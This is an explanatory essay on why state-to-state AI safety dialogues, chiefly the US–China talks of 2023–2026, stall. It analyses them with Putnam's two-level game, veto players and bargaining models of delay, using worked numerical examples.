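# Why international AI safety dialogues between states stall

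## What these talks are and when they count as stalled

An international AI safety dialogue is a series of official talks between governments about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Officials discuss what the most capable systems might do, who might misuse them, and how far armed forces should rely on them. The talks need not aim at a signed agreement. Officials may meet to compare concerns, agree on definitions, or arrange for one government to warn another when something goes wrong. The current talks began in 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit and the American and Chinese presidents agreed that their officials should discuss AI. Most rounds since then have ended without a binding text, a working mechanism or a date for the next meeting.

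### Who takes part

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. In Track 2 talks, everyone comes from outside government, including retired officers, academics and people from companies. Track 1.5 talks mix the two groups, and the officials often attend in a personal capacity.

In May 2024, for example, American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI, which was Track 1. At about the same time, a Track 2 group met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes that group's work through interviews with two participants. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior US official who spoke anonymously.

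The practical difference is that what outside experts say doesn't commit their governments. R. David Edelman, a former US official, has spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he argued that outside experts can explore where two countries' policies might overlap while both governments keep "total deniability". Officials can later take up an idea or drop it.

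The official and unofficial tracks are connected. The Americans going to Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One participant told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the two presidents' list in 2023 without Track 2 talks. That may well be right, but participants could be overstating their own influence.

Meetings do not always fit the labels. The US-China Political Dialogue, held in Beijing on 12 November 2026, comes close to Track 1.5. According to *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (News, 2026), the Chinese side included government agencies and local governments as well as think tanks and universities, while the Americans came from political parties, business and the "strategic" community. On that list, only the Chinese side included people who could speak for a government.

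### What they talk about

Much of the recent discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The fear is that a developer will release one without adequate testing or lose control of it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the 2026 dialogue with China, said in November that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

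The two governments' interests look closest on misuse. Edelman named biological weapons and AI-assisted hacking by non-state groups as worries on both sides. Hacking is an awkward shared topic, though, because US officials also accuse China of planting malware in American power, water and transport systems (China-US Focus, *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue*, 2024).

Military AI covers autonomous weapons and software that advises commanders. The Track 2 group that met in Thailand had spent years on this subject, and its members lost a good deal of time before they noticed that the two sides meant different things by "lethal autonomous weapons". In one role-play, a faulty algorithm caused one invented country's weapon to kill a pilot from another. The players soon concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident if the countries were rivals. This led the group to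 shift its focus from general principles to testing standards and rules for investigating accidents.

The narrowest subject is nuclear command, specifically whether humans should always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

Trade is a recurring issue in AI safety talks. In Geneva, the Chinese delegates pressed the United States to loosen its limits on technology exports. But when Bessent proposed an AI alert system in September 2026, chip export controls stayed out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Requiring a concession on chips before moving forward on safety is an example of issue linkage.

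States discuss these subjects in several forums. The United States and China talk directly. A wider group of governments has met at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, and another summit series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain, covers military uses. States also discuss autonomous weapons under the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and AI governance more broadly in a newer UN Global Dialogue. The G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China, does its own work on AI.

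### A scale of output

Output is what a round leaves behind. It runs from almost nothing to law:

1. Separate readouts. A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting. The Geneva talks produced no joint statement and no deliverables, only each side's account.
2. A joint statement, in which the governments put their names to the same words. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023.
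3. An agreed channel: the governments announce that they will open a line for a stated purpose. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short dispatch from China's state news agency, reported such an agreement in September 2026, for AI-related incidents.
4. A working channel, with people assigned to it, a known procedure and regular use. The nearest US–China example lies outside AI. Under an agreement of 1998 on safety at sea and in the air, officers from both militaries meet twice a year, and in November 2026 they settled the agenda for their 2027 working group, as Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports.
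5. A politically binding commitment: a promise about conduct that has no legal force but costs a government some reputation to break. The United States wrote a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and by mid-2024 more than 50 other governments supported it. China declined to sign.
6. A treaty, which binds in law the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe opened one on AI for signature in 2024; it leaves out national defence.

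News reports easily confuse an agreed channel with a working one. In October 2026, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account belonging to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the US–China incident channel still needed rules on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it.

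The scale ranks outputs by form, not by how much they improve safety. A hotline that duty officers on both sides answer might prevent more harm than a declaration with fifty signatures, though China-US Focus doubted the value of an AI hotline because earlier crisis lines between Washington and Beijing had worked badly.

### Stalls, and things that look like stalls

A dialogue counts as stalled when the governments involved miss the next step they announced, whether that step is a meeting, a text or a working mechanism. This test is deliberately limited to what governments promised and excludes what outsiders hoped the talks would achieve.

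The US–China dialogue shows how the test works. In September 2026 the two governments announced another round for November. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave that month for the meeting, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the 27th. The dialogue had therefore not stalled as of 25 November. It would count as stalled if the month ended without a meeting, despite the two presidents' public hug at their November summit, which The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes.

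Slow progress is different from stalling. Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, recalled that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the group would suddenly get much more done. Such a dialogue can meet on schedule and still appear stalled to outsiders for a year or two.

A breakdown is usually easier to spot than a stall, because a government openly calls off the talks, often over an unrelated quarrel. China suspended its maritime safety meetings with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In a stall, the month planned for a meeting may pass with no announcement and no delegation travelling.

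Some talks are not designed to produce an agreement. Track 2 talks are like this by nature, and so are some official rounds. China-US Focus wrote that the Geneva meeting yielded no concrete decisions "as expected", so the missing joint statement was not a stall. But after talks produce nothing, any government can claim that it never wanted more. The best check on that claim is what the government announced beforehand, which is the main reason for defining a stall by announced steps.

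### Three measures

The simplest measure is the time between rounds, but even this depends on what counts as a round. China's commerce ministry described the September 2026 talks as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Counting from the Geneva talks gives a gap of 28 months, but there is no long gap if the September talks began a new series.

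Gaps between AI safety talks also need to be compared with gaps in other talks. The United States and the European Union let more than two years pass after September 2024 before they resumed their dialogue about China, according to Shorouk News' *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل*. They are allies and the subject was not AI, so a long silence is weak evidence of distrust or of anything peculiar to AI.

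The highest output reached is the furthest point a dialogue has reached on the scale. It distinguishes talks that produce only readouts from talks that produce commitments, but it never falls, so a dialogue that agrees to set up a channel keeps its place on the scale even if nobody builds the channel.

The third measure, the share of announced steps carried out, comes closest to the definition of a stall. The US–China Board of Trade scores well on it. The two presidents agreed to create the body in May 2026, it began operating in late September, and its agriculture group met on 23 and 24 November, according to *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026). The AI incident channel is harder to score because Xinhua's dispatch gave no date for it, and an undated promise can go unfulfilled for years without being late. The share also depends on what governments choose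 to announce. Two governments that carry out half of a long list look like they are failing, while a promise only to "strengthen communication" contains no specific step that an observer can check. The share therefore means little unless it is reported with the highest output.

### What the evidence can establish

Readouts and official announcements are good evidence of when a meeting took place, who attended and whether a common text exists, but poor evidence of what happened in the meeting. Their adjectives are too formulaic to show how the talks went. Chinese official accounts used the phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive" for trade consultations in September 2026, for the Political Dialogue on 12 November and for the farm talks later that month. They described the maritime talks as "candid, practical and constructive".

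Omissions cause more serious trouble. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent told the television channel CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control and did not mention armed forces. The published record is compatible with an agreement that Beijing preferred not to publish, but also with Bessent having made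 a general remark sound more definite than it was.

Testimony can fill such gaps, but it can also distort what happened. Both governments expressed satisfaction after Geneva. Hass later called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. His account is more informative than the official one, but he had been outside government for years by then, so it is presumably second-hand. People who were present often speak anonymously or on conditions; DefenseScoop agreed to hold its story until the Thailand meeting was over. Laws and agency rules establish whose consent a negotiator formally needs, but they don't show who prevailed in a dispute at a particular time.

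Robert Putnam's term "win-set" means all the possible agreements that would win approval at home. Formal models based on this idea can be used to prove that talks may fail even when both negotiators want a deal, but not that any particular round failed for this reason. Several quite different models also predict delay, so observing a delay does little to show which one is right.

Forums vary in whether they let any state block a decision, but they also differ in membership, subject and age. There are only a handful of them, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one feature. Older security talks have opened archives and known outcomes, which AI talks do not yet have. However, Cold War negotiators were bargaining over weapons that their own governments held, while AI, as Edelman points out, is largely a private-sector invention on which no state has a monopoly.

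Statistical studies can find patterns across hundreds of agreements, but they tend to miss the dialogues that matter most here, which faded away without producing one. The US–China AI talks had run to only two official rounds by 25 November 2026, too few for much statistical analysis. Experiments get around the shortage of cases by randomly assigning people to different bargaining conditions, so researchers can tell what caused a difference in results. However, the participants are mostly students or members of the public who bargain for an hour or so over small sums, and no ministry can overrule them.

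## Theory: domestic approval and the two-level game

A negotiator who reaches an agreement abroad usually needs approval for it at home. That can mean a vote in parliament, or just the cooperation of a ministry that would have to implement it. Putnam (1988) described this as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, and most later models start from his version.

### The two levels

Putnam began with a successful negotiation, the 1978 Bonn summit. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by an extra 1 percent of GNP, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and US President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept nearly all of these promises. In each country, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor,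 acted reluctant in public while other governments pushed him into a stimulus he privately favored. Putnam thought neither foreign pressure nor domestic politics alone would have produced the deal.

Robert Putnam split negotiation into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each of them discusses with people at home whether to ratify it. Real talks are less orderly, because negotiators consult at home before they travel and may give up on an agreement they expect people at home to refuse. In the 1980s, for example, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages, but their talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

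People at Level II can accept or reject the agreement, but they can't change it without reopening negotiations. Their win-set therefore depends on which agreements they prefer to no agreement. Both countries have to approve the same terms, so a deal is possible only where their win-sets overlap. Large win-sets are more likely to overlap than small ones.

### An example with numbers

Suppose states A and B are negotiating how much information to share after a serious AI incident, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 (everything, including technical logs). A's leader would accept anything from 20 to 60, and B's leader anything from 40 to 80. Within the overlap, from 40 to 60, A's leader prefers a lower number and B's leader a higher one.

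Each leader may also need the consent of an agency. A's agency fears exposing secrets and accepts only 20 to 45. B's agency thinks a vague warning is worse than none and accepts only 50 to 80.

| Who has to agree | A accepts | B accepts | Possible agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaders only | 20–60 | 40–80 | 40–60 |
| The leaders and A's agency | 20–45 | 40–80 | 40–45 |
| The leaders and B's agency | 20–60 | 50–80 | 50–60 |
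| The leaders and both agencies | 20–45 | 50–80 | None |

With both agencies involved, A can't go above 45 and B can't go below 50, so they can't agree, even though both leaders would be happy to sign at 50. An outsider would see both leaders sincerely say they want an incident channel, but the channel would never open. Blaming one agency would be a mistake, since the two states could reach an agreement if only one agency were involved.

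The agencies in this example are veto players. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as any person or group, institutional or partisan, whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The number of veto players matters less than what each would accept. If A had a second agency that accepted 20 to 50, it would make no difference, because the first agency already refuses everything above 45, but a second agency that accepted only 20 to 35 would end the talks by itself.

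If an agency objects but A's leader can overrule it, the agency is not a veto player, and the possible agreements go back to 40–60. However, overruling an agency takes time and causes resentment, and a leader may not think a modest agreement is worth the trouble. An agency could therefore have a veto in practice over an incident channel, even if the leader would overrule it on something they cared about more.

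### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

Putnam thought that the size of a win-set depends on what people at home want and which coalitions they can form, on the country's political institutions, and on the negotiator's own strategy.

The first of these includes how much people would lose if the talks failed. Those who would lose little have less reason to compromise. An agency that protects secrets, for instance, would take the blame for a leak but probably not for an accident that a foreign warning could have prevented, so it would likely be stricter than a leader who has to worry about both. Putnam expected fairly self-sufficient countries like the United States to have small win-sets, since most of their citizens lose less when there is no agreement. Publicity can also shrink a win-set by drawing in people who care little whether the talks fail, which Putnam gave as one reason diplomats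 value secrecy.

Disagreement at home can also make an international agreement easier to reach. Suppose that 45 percent of the people whose approval counts want plan X but would rather have no agreement than plan Y. Another 45 percent want Y but would rather have no agreement than X. The remaining 10 percent prefer Y but would accept either. Each plan then beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so the negotiator can accept whichever one the other country prefers. If instead 90 percent want X and reject Y, the country is more united, but Y is no longer in its win-set.

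This seems to conflict with a model in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics* (Milner and Rosendorff 1996), where cooperation becomes less likely as government becomes more divided. I expect the effect to depend on the kind of division.

In Putnam's example, the two factions want different agreements, so a foreign government has two chances to find one that passes. When everyone at home sees sharing as a drawback and disagrees only about how much to tolerate, the strictest veto player sets the limit. Sharing incident information looks more like the second case, because few officials in A will complain that their country is telling B too little.

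Institutions determine how much support an agreement needs. Requiring a two-thirds vote almost always leaves a smaller win-set than requiring a simple majority. A governing party with strong discipline has a larger win-set because its leader can count on more votes.

Negotiators can also try to enlarge a win-set with side payments, benefits offered in return for support. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other benefits before they voted on the Panama Canal Treaty. The benefit has to reach those whose support is needed. In the example above, giving A's leader a trade concession would achieve nothing if the agency still refused to go above 45. A technical safeguard for the agency's secrets might persuade it to accept 52, which would make agreements from 50 to 52 possible.

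The same reasoning applies to issue linkage. Offering China looser limits on chip exports would help a safety agreement only if it won over somebody there who was blocking it. It would also give a say to American officials who control exports and had no say over the original agreement. Putnam warned that if every group at home sets the position on its own issue, the resulting package will almost certainly be unacceptable abroad.

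### Broken promises and the leader's own veto

A government defects voluntarily when it could keep an agreement but decides it would do better to break it. Defection is involuntary when the negotiator means to keep the agreement but can't get it ratified. For example, American negotiators agreed during the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports for tariffs, but Congress refused to approve the change.

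The other government may not be able to tell which kind of defection it faces, particularly since a negotiator who has changed his mind can blame his legislature. But the two kinds need different remedies. The prospect of future dealings discourages a government from cheating but does little to help a leader who lacks the votes. If A's leader promised 50 and the agency then withheld the information, threatening A's leader would not make the channel work. B would have done better to find out beforehand what the agency would accept.

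Leaders can also block agreements themselves. Putnam's main example is the Treaty of Versailles. He wrote that the best evidence suggests about 80 percent of the American public and the Senate would have supported the treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted them. President Woodrow Wilson refused to accept the reservations. Leaders may also avoid an agreement that would pass because winning approval would use up political capital or upset the coalition that keeps them in office.

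It is hard to blame a stall on domestic opposition, because a leader can misrepresent what domestic agencies would accept. Suppose A's agency would accept anything up to 60, but A's leader won't go above 35. The talks fail because B needs at least 40, and A's leader can say with regret that the agency made a deal impossible.

### Do tied hands help a negotiator?

If A and B split the difference, the leaders alone would settle at 50, but with A's agency involved they would settle at 42.5, which is better for A. Thomas Schelling described this advantage in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): "The power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions." American officials used it in the Panama Canal talks, when the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

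Schelling knew that this could cause a deadlock. Later researchers called his claim that domestic constraints can help a negotiator the Schelling conjecture, and tried to work out when it holds. *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) argues that a hostile legislature helps the executive get concessions only if it is not too hostile. With the numbers above, A gains as its agency's maximum falls from 60 towards 40, but below 40 no deal is possible.

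Milner and Rosendorff also added an election to their model, which leaves the executive less sure of what the legislature will accept. Deeper divisions in government then make failed ratification more likely and reduce the executive's influence over the foreign country. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objected that their method of predicting the bargain doesn't allow for compromises we should expect negotiators to make, which is a reason to be careful with the exact terms the model predicts.

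Most early models put domestic constraints on only one side. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) puts them on both. As in Schelling's result, when one negotiator is tightly constrained and the other is not, the tightly constrained one does better than if neither had any constraint, and the other does worse. But when the negotiators have incomplete information, the reverse can happen. They can even take longer to agree and both end up worse off than without constraints.

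AI talks plausibly meet the conditions for this kind of delay. When A says its agency won't go above 45, B has good reason to doubt it, because every negotiator benefits from claiming such a limit. Putnam quotes an experienced British diplomat who called this "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". If B holds out for 55 and the limit is real, both sides lose time. Tarar's result shows this can happen, but not how often.

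Whether a domestic constraint helps a negotiator also depends on whose objections create it. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, found that a nationally elected president gains from being constrained, but that an executive can lose when the constraint comes from constituencies other than his own. This can happen in a coalition government whose parties answer to opposing groups of voters, where the leader may get a tougher agreement that pleases someone else's supporters.

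Most of these models assume that ratifiers simply compare the agreement with the status quo. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys instead let them reject an acceptable agreement in the hope of getting a better one later, and he found the Schelling effect in cases where earlier models had not. The effect failed only in extreme cases, when negotiators were very impatient and what they were dividing was hard to split. However, his model assumes that everyone, including the ratifier, prefers any possible agreement to none. An agency that sees a foreign incident channel as a security risk doesn't fit that assumption.

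### Elections and changes of government

An election can change who has to honor an agreement. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, modeled a foreign government that negotiates with a country before and after an election there. The country has two parties, one dovish and one hawkish. The foreign government can ask for a medium concession of 1/3 or a large one of 2/3. The dove would accept either. The hawk would honor a medium concession but abandon a large one after the election, leaving the foreign government with none.

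The foreign government can also wait, and then demand the large concession from the dove or the medium one from the hawk. In their numerical example, each period is worth 8/9 to the foreign government with the large concession, 5/9 with the medium one, 0 with none, and −1 without an agreement. Let δ be the weight of the period after the election relative to the period before it. If the dove is in office, each party has an even chance of winning, and the talks don't affect the vote, the three choices are worth:

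- Large concession now: 8/9 + (4/9)δ
- Medium concession now: 5/9 + (5/9)δ
- Waiting: −1 + (13/18)δ

The large concession is best when δ is below 3, and the medium one from 3 to about 9.3. Above that, the foreign government does best to wait. A high δ means the election is close. If δ measured only time and the next government would serve four years, waiting would be best only in about the last five months before the vote. The payoffs are invented, so the five months are not a forecast, but the calculation shows that a government can rationally stop negotiating shortly before an election even though it wants an agreement.

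The result changes when voters care about the agreement. If they consider what each party could negotiate later, a hawk may reject a deal she likes, because leaving the matter open lets her campaign as the tougher negotiator. Most voters probably pay little attention to how governments report AI incidents, so the simpler version of the model seems closer to the present case.

*Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018) gives reasons to doubt that elections generally cause delay. In its model, governments bargain over a payment of any size instead of choosing from a short list of concessions. When the talks don't affect the election, the governments sign whenever the agreement immediately benefits them jointly, no matter who is likely to win. When voters do respond to the talks, a nearby election makes agreement more likely if the incumbent is friendly to the project, because both governments want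 voters to keep the friendly party in power. It makes agreement less likely if the incumbent is hostile.

The theory therefore predicts a pause most clearly when a hawkish incumbent faces a close vote, or when a foreign government expects to get more from the next leader. It doesn't predict that every dialogue will slow down before an election. The US–China talks in Geneva took place about six months before an American presidential election, so China may have had a reason to wait, but the timing doesn't show that it waited.

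A new leader may want to renegotiate agreements made by the previous government. Britain's Conservative government took the country into the European Economic Community in 1973, and the Labour government elected the next year reopened the terms. A leader who is willing to leave an agreement has the most leverage. Governments that expect a hawkish leader to take power on the other side should therefore prefer modest agreements that the new leader would have no reason to abandon.

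### Treaties and executive statements

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. Suppose A has the same rule and 34 of its senators refuse anything above 38. A treaty with B is then impossible, since B won't accept less than 40. If A's leader can instead issue a joint statement without a vote, a deal between 40 and 45 is possible again.

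American presidents often make international agreements without congressional approval. *Reelection and Renegotiation* notes that they can use executive agreements and non-binding commitments, and gives the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an example. Melnick and Smith go further and describe formal ratification as rare. The two-level game would explain little about most diplomacy if "ratification" meant only a vote in the legislature.

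A later president can more easily drop an agreement made without a Senate vote, as Donald Trump did when he withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018. Without the vote, the negotiator also can no longer turn down foreign demands by saying the Senate would reject them.

An executive statement removes only the need for Senate approval. If an agency holds the information, the government still needs that agency's cooperation to share it, whatever the two leaders have signed. In the example, the agency's limit stays at 45.

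The fewer domestic actors who must approve an agreement, the easier it should be to reach. A joint statement of principles needs only the leaders and perhaps a few advisers, while an incident channel needs agencies to supply staff and hand over information. The theory therefore predicts that governments will announce channels more readily than they get them working, and will produce far more statements than treaties. Governments that wanted only good publicity would behave the same way, so this pattern can't show that domestic approval is the obstacle.

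### Does the theory apply to China?

Putnam's theory can apply to both sides of the US–China talks, even though China's leaders don't face a legislature that is likely to vote down a treaty they support. He defined ratification as any decision at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before a government can endorse it or carry it out. Government agencies can make that decision, and the process need not be democratic. Under the prevailing reading of Japan's constitution in 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

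Under this broad definition, a Chinese ministry or the Chinese military could be a veto player. But proving that either is one would require evidence that it could stop an agreement the top leadership wanted, or at least delay it long enough to matter.

The theory's predictions depend on whether anyone at home can constrain China's leader. Putnam argued that leaders free from domestic pressure have larger win-sets, which makes agreement easier, but bargain from a weaker position because they can't credibly claim that domestic opposition prevents concessions. If China's leader can overrule every agency, a stall must come from the American side, his own preferences, or something outside the model.

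If China's leader can't overrule domestic opponents of an agreement, the constraint is real but hard for foreigners to verify. An American negotiator can point to senators who have said publicly how they will vote, whereas the Americans can't easily check a Chinese negotiator's claim that the military would object. The constraint would therefore bring China little bargaining advantage, and doubt about it could cause the kind of delay that Tarar described.

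### The risk of circular reasoning

Analysts can easily make the theory impossible to disprove by inferring the win-sets from the outcome, concluding that they overlapped if talks succeeded and were too small if talks failed.

Putnam criticized other scholars for a similar mistake. They explained foreign policy by the "strength" of a state, which was so hard to measure that the explanation risked becoming a tautology. He wrote that a testable two-level theory needs a separate theory of domestic politics that identifies who has power at home and what they want.

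Researchers testing the theory have to estimate the win-sets before the result is known. They could use laws on sharing classified information, agencies' earlier positions on similar proposals, or senators' public statements. If those sources put A's maximum at 45 and B's minimum at 50, the theory predicts that the talks will fail. An agreement at 48 would then show that the estimates were wrong or that someone had less veto power than it seemed. Researchers can't explain away the failed prediction by deciding afterwards that A's agency must have been more flexible.

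The estimates will often be poor. The negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics, even though they had better access than most outside researchers do. Archives can help decades later. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses them to challenge Putnam's theory, with the talks on ending the Vietnam War as its case.

Comparing progress across topics may be more useful for now. The same two governments, with the same leaders, discuss some topics that need an agency's cooperation and others that don't. If domestic approval is the main obstacle, they should make more progress on the topics that don't need it. Putnam proposed another test based on where governments direct their concessions. If they are playing a two-level game, each government should aim its concessions at the people in the other country whose support is in doubt, even when a different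 concession would be worth more to that country as a whole.

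## Theory: bargaining models of delay

Domestic opposition can leave two governments with no agreement that both could ratify. But governments also take years over agreements that would benefit both of them. In the incident-sharing example, if only the two leaders had to agree, they could settle anywhere from 40 to 60, and they have no incident channel while they argue about the number. Economists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why negotiators would accept this delay.

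### Why delay needs explaining

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who have to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal. They take turns until they agree. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the pie's value to each player by 0.9, which is called the discount factor.

Let x be the share a proposer can get. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth 0.9x today. So she will accept 0.9x now, leaving the proposer 1 − 0.9x. This is the proposer's share, so x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives x = 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 percent. The responder accepts the other 47 percent in the first round.

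If the first proposer has discount factor δ₁ and the responder has δ₂, the proposer gets a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). A player with a factor of 0.9 facing one with 0.8 gets 71 percent if it proposes first and 64 percent if it responds. Patience changes the split, but the players still agree at once because both can work out how the bargaining would end.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, raised the same puzzle about fighting. Under broad conditions there is a settlement that both states would prefer to war, so why do they sometimes fail to reach it? He found essentially two rational explanations. Either states have private information and may gain by misrepresenting it, or they can't commit to keeping the bargain. Both problems can also explain why talks stall. A stalled AI dialogue harms its participants much less than a war, though, so less severe problems can cause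 one.

Agreement can be delayed even when neither side has private information. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) describes bargaining in which the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on what each of them does in the meantime. Rubinstein's model predicts a single outcome, but this one allows several, some of which involve delay. Governments discussing AI are in a similar position because they continue to fund research and restrict exports between meetings.

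### Waiting to show that you can wait

In Rubinstein's model, each player knows how much the other loses by waiting, but negotiators usually don't. Suppose state B could get an agreement worth 6 a year or one worth 4, and it discounts the future at 10 percent a year. State A would grant the better terms if it believed B could easily do without an agreement. B can say so, but it would say the same if it were desperate.

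Waiting is harder to fake. Suppose a needy B loses 2 a year without an agreement, while a relaxed B loses nothing. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the needy B would rather take 4 a year now than wait more than about 2.9 years for 6 a year, while the relaxed B would wait up to about 4.1 years. If B holds out for three years, A can conclude that B is relaxed and give it the better terms. At a discount rate of 5 percent, B would have to wait nearly six years to prove this, because a needy B would also be willing to wait longer.

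In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) modeled a version in which both states hide their costs. The winner gets 1 a year and the loser gets 0. Going without an agreement costs each state c a year, where c is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. A state holds out for (1/r) ln[c/(2(c − 1))] years, where r is the discount rate. With r at 10 percent, a state with a cost of 2 concedes immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 waits about 4 years, and one with a cost of 1.2 waits about 11.

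Fearon gives the expected delay as roughly 1/r, or ten years here. However, that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would quit. The dispute ends as soon as either state quits, which under his formula for holding out takes (1 − ln 2)/r on average, or about three years. The delay still doubles when the discount rate r halves.

Governments have plenty to hide in AI talks, including how much they fear an accident and what their unreleased models can do. They may also have ways other than delay to reveal this information. Trager (2016) reviews research on how adversaries communicate through costly, costless and inadvertent signals. For example, a government that took the small risk of reporting its own AI incidents first would show that it wanted the exchange.

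### Holding out for better terms

Two governments can delay agreement even when each knows everything about the other's interests. Fearon modeled this delay as a war of attrition, in which the first side to give way accepts the other's terms.

A simplified version needs some strong assumptions. Only two agreements are possible. Under either one, the side that gives way gets L a year forever and the other gets H. Without an agreement, both get 0. Both sides discount the future at rate r, and each knows what the other stands to gain. Both would keep whichever agreement they reached.

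1. Holding out costs a side L for each year it waits, because it could have had L by giving way.
2. If the other side gives way first, the winner gets an extra H − L a year, which is worth (H − L)/r today.
3. Neither side can know when the other will quit. If A knew that B would quit next week, A would wait, and if A knew that B never would, A would give way now. Both keep holding out only if the chance of winning exactly balances the cost of waiting.
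4. If λ is the rate at which each side gives way, the balance is λ(H − L)/r = L, so λ = rL/(H − L).
5. The talks end when either side gives way, which happens at rate 2λ. The expected delay is therefore (H − L)/(2rL).

With H = 6 and L = 4, a discount rate of 10 percent gives an expected delay of 2.5 years. Lowering the rate to 5 percent raises the expected delay to 5 years, because the prize for winning doubles from 20 to 40 and both sides have more reason to hold out.

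At 10 percent, an immediate agreement would be worth 60 to one side and 40 to the other. If both hold out, each can expect only 40, which is what it would get by giving way on the first day. On average, the delay wastes the entire 20 they were competing for.

Greater patience does make an agreement easier to enforce. Suppose the side with the worse terms could cheat and get 24 a year until the other side noticed, after which the agreement would collapse for good. At a discount rate of 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if it can go unnoticed for more than about 22 months, and at 5 percent the threshold rises to about 44 months. But halving the discount rate also doubles the expected time it takes to reach the agreement.

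Fearon also concluded that governments have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement's terms if they think they could never enforce it. They may instead talk about how to make enforcement possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. Researchers who study only serious negotiations will therefore see many arguments about terms and few about cheating, even if fear of cheating prevented most agreements.

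This result depends heavily on the assumption that only two agreements are possible. If the governments could settle on 5 each, and each knew everything about the other, they would normally do so at once, as in Rubinstein's model. Fearon admits this but points out that making a new offer can be difficult when a leader has to get several agencies to support it. Some questions are also hard to split, such as whether an incident channel covers military systems. When there are many possible agreements and governments have private information, some models predict long delays and others almost none.

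Even under the two-agreement assumption, waiting is only one possible outcome. One side may instead give way immediately because both expect it to. When they do wait, the length of the delay is random. With an expected delay of 2.5 years, half of all disputes end within about 21 months, but 14 percent last more than five years under identical conditions. *War Is in the Error Term* makes a similar objection to Fearon's explanation of war, comparing the task of explaining an individual war to that of explaining why a coin toss came up heads.

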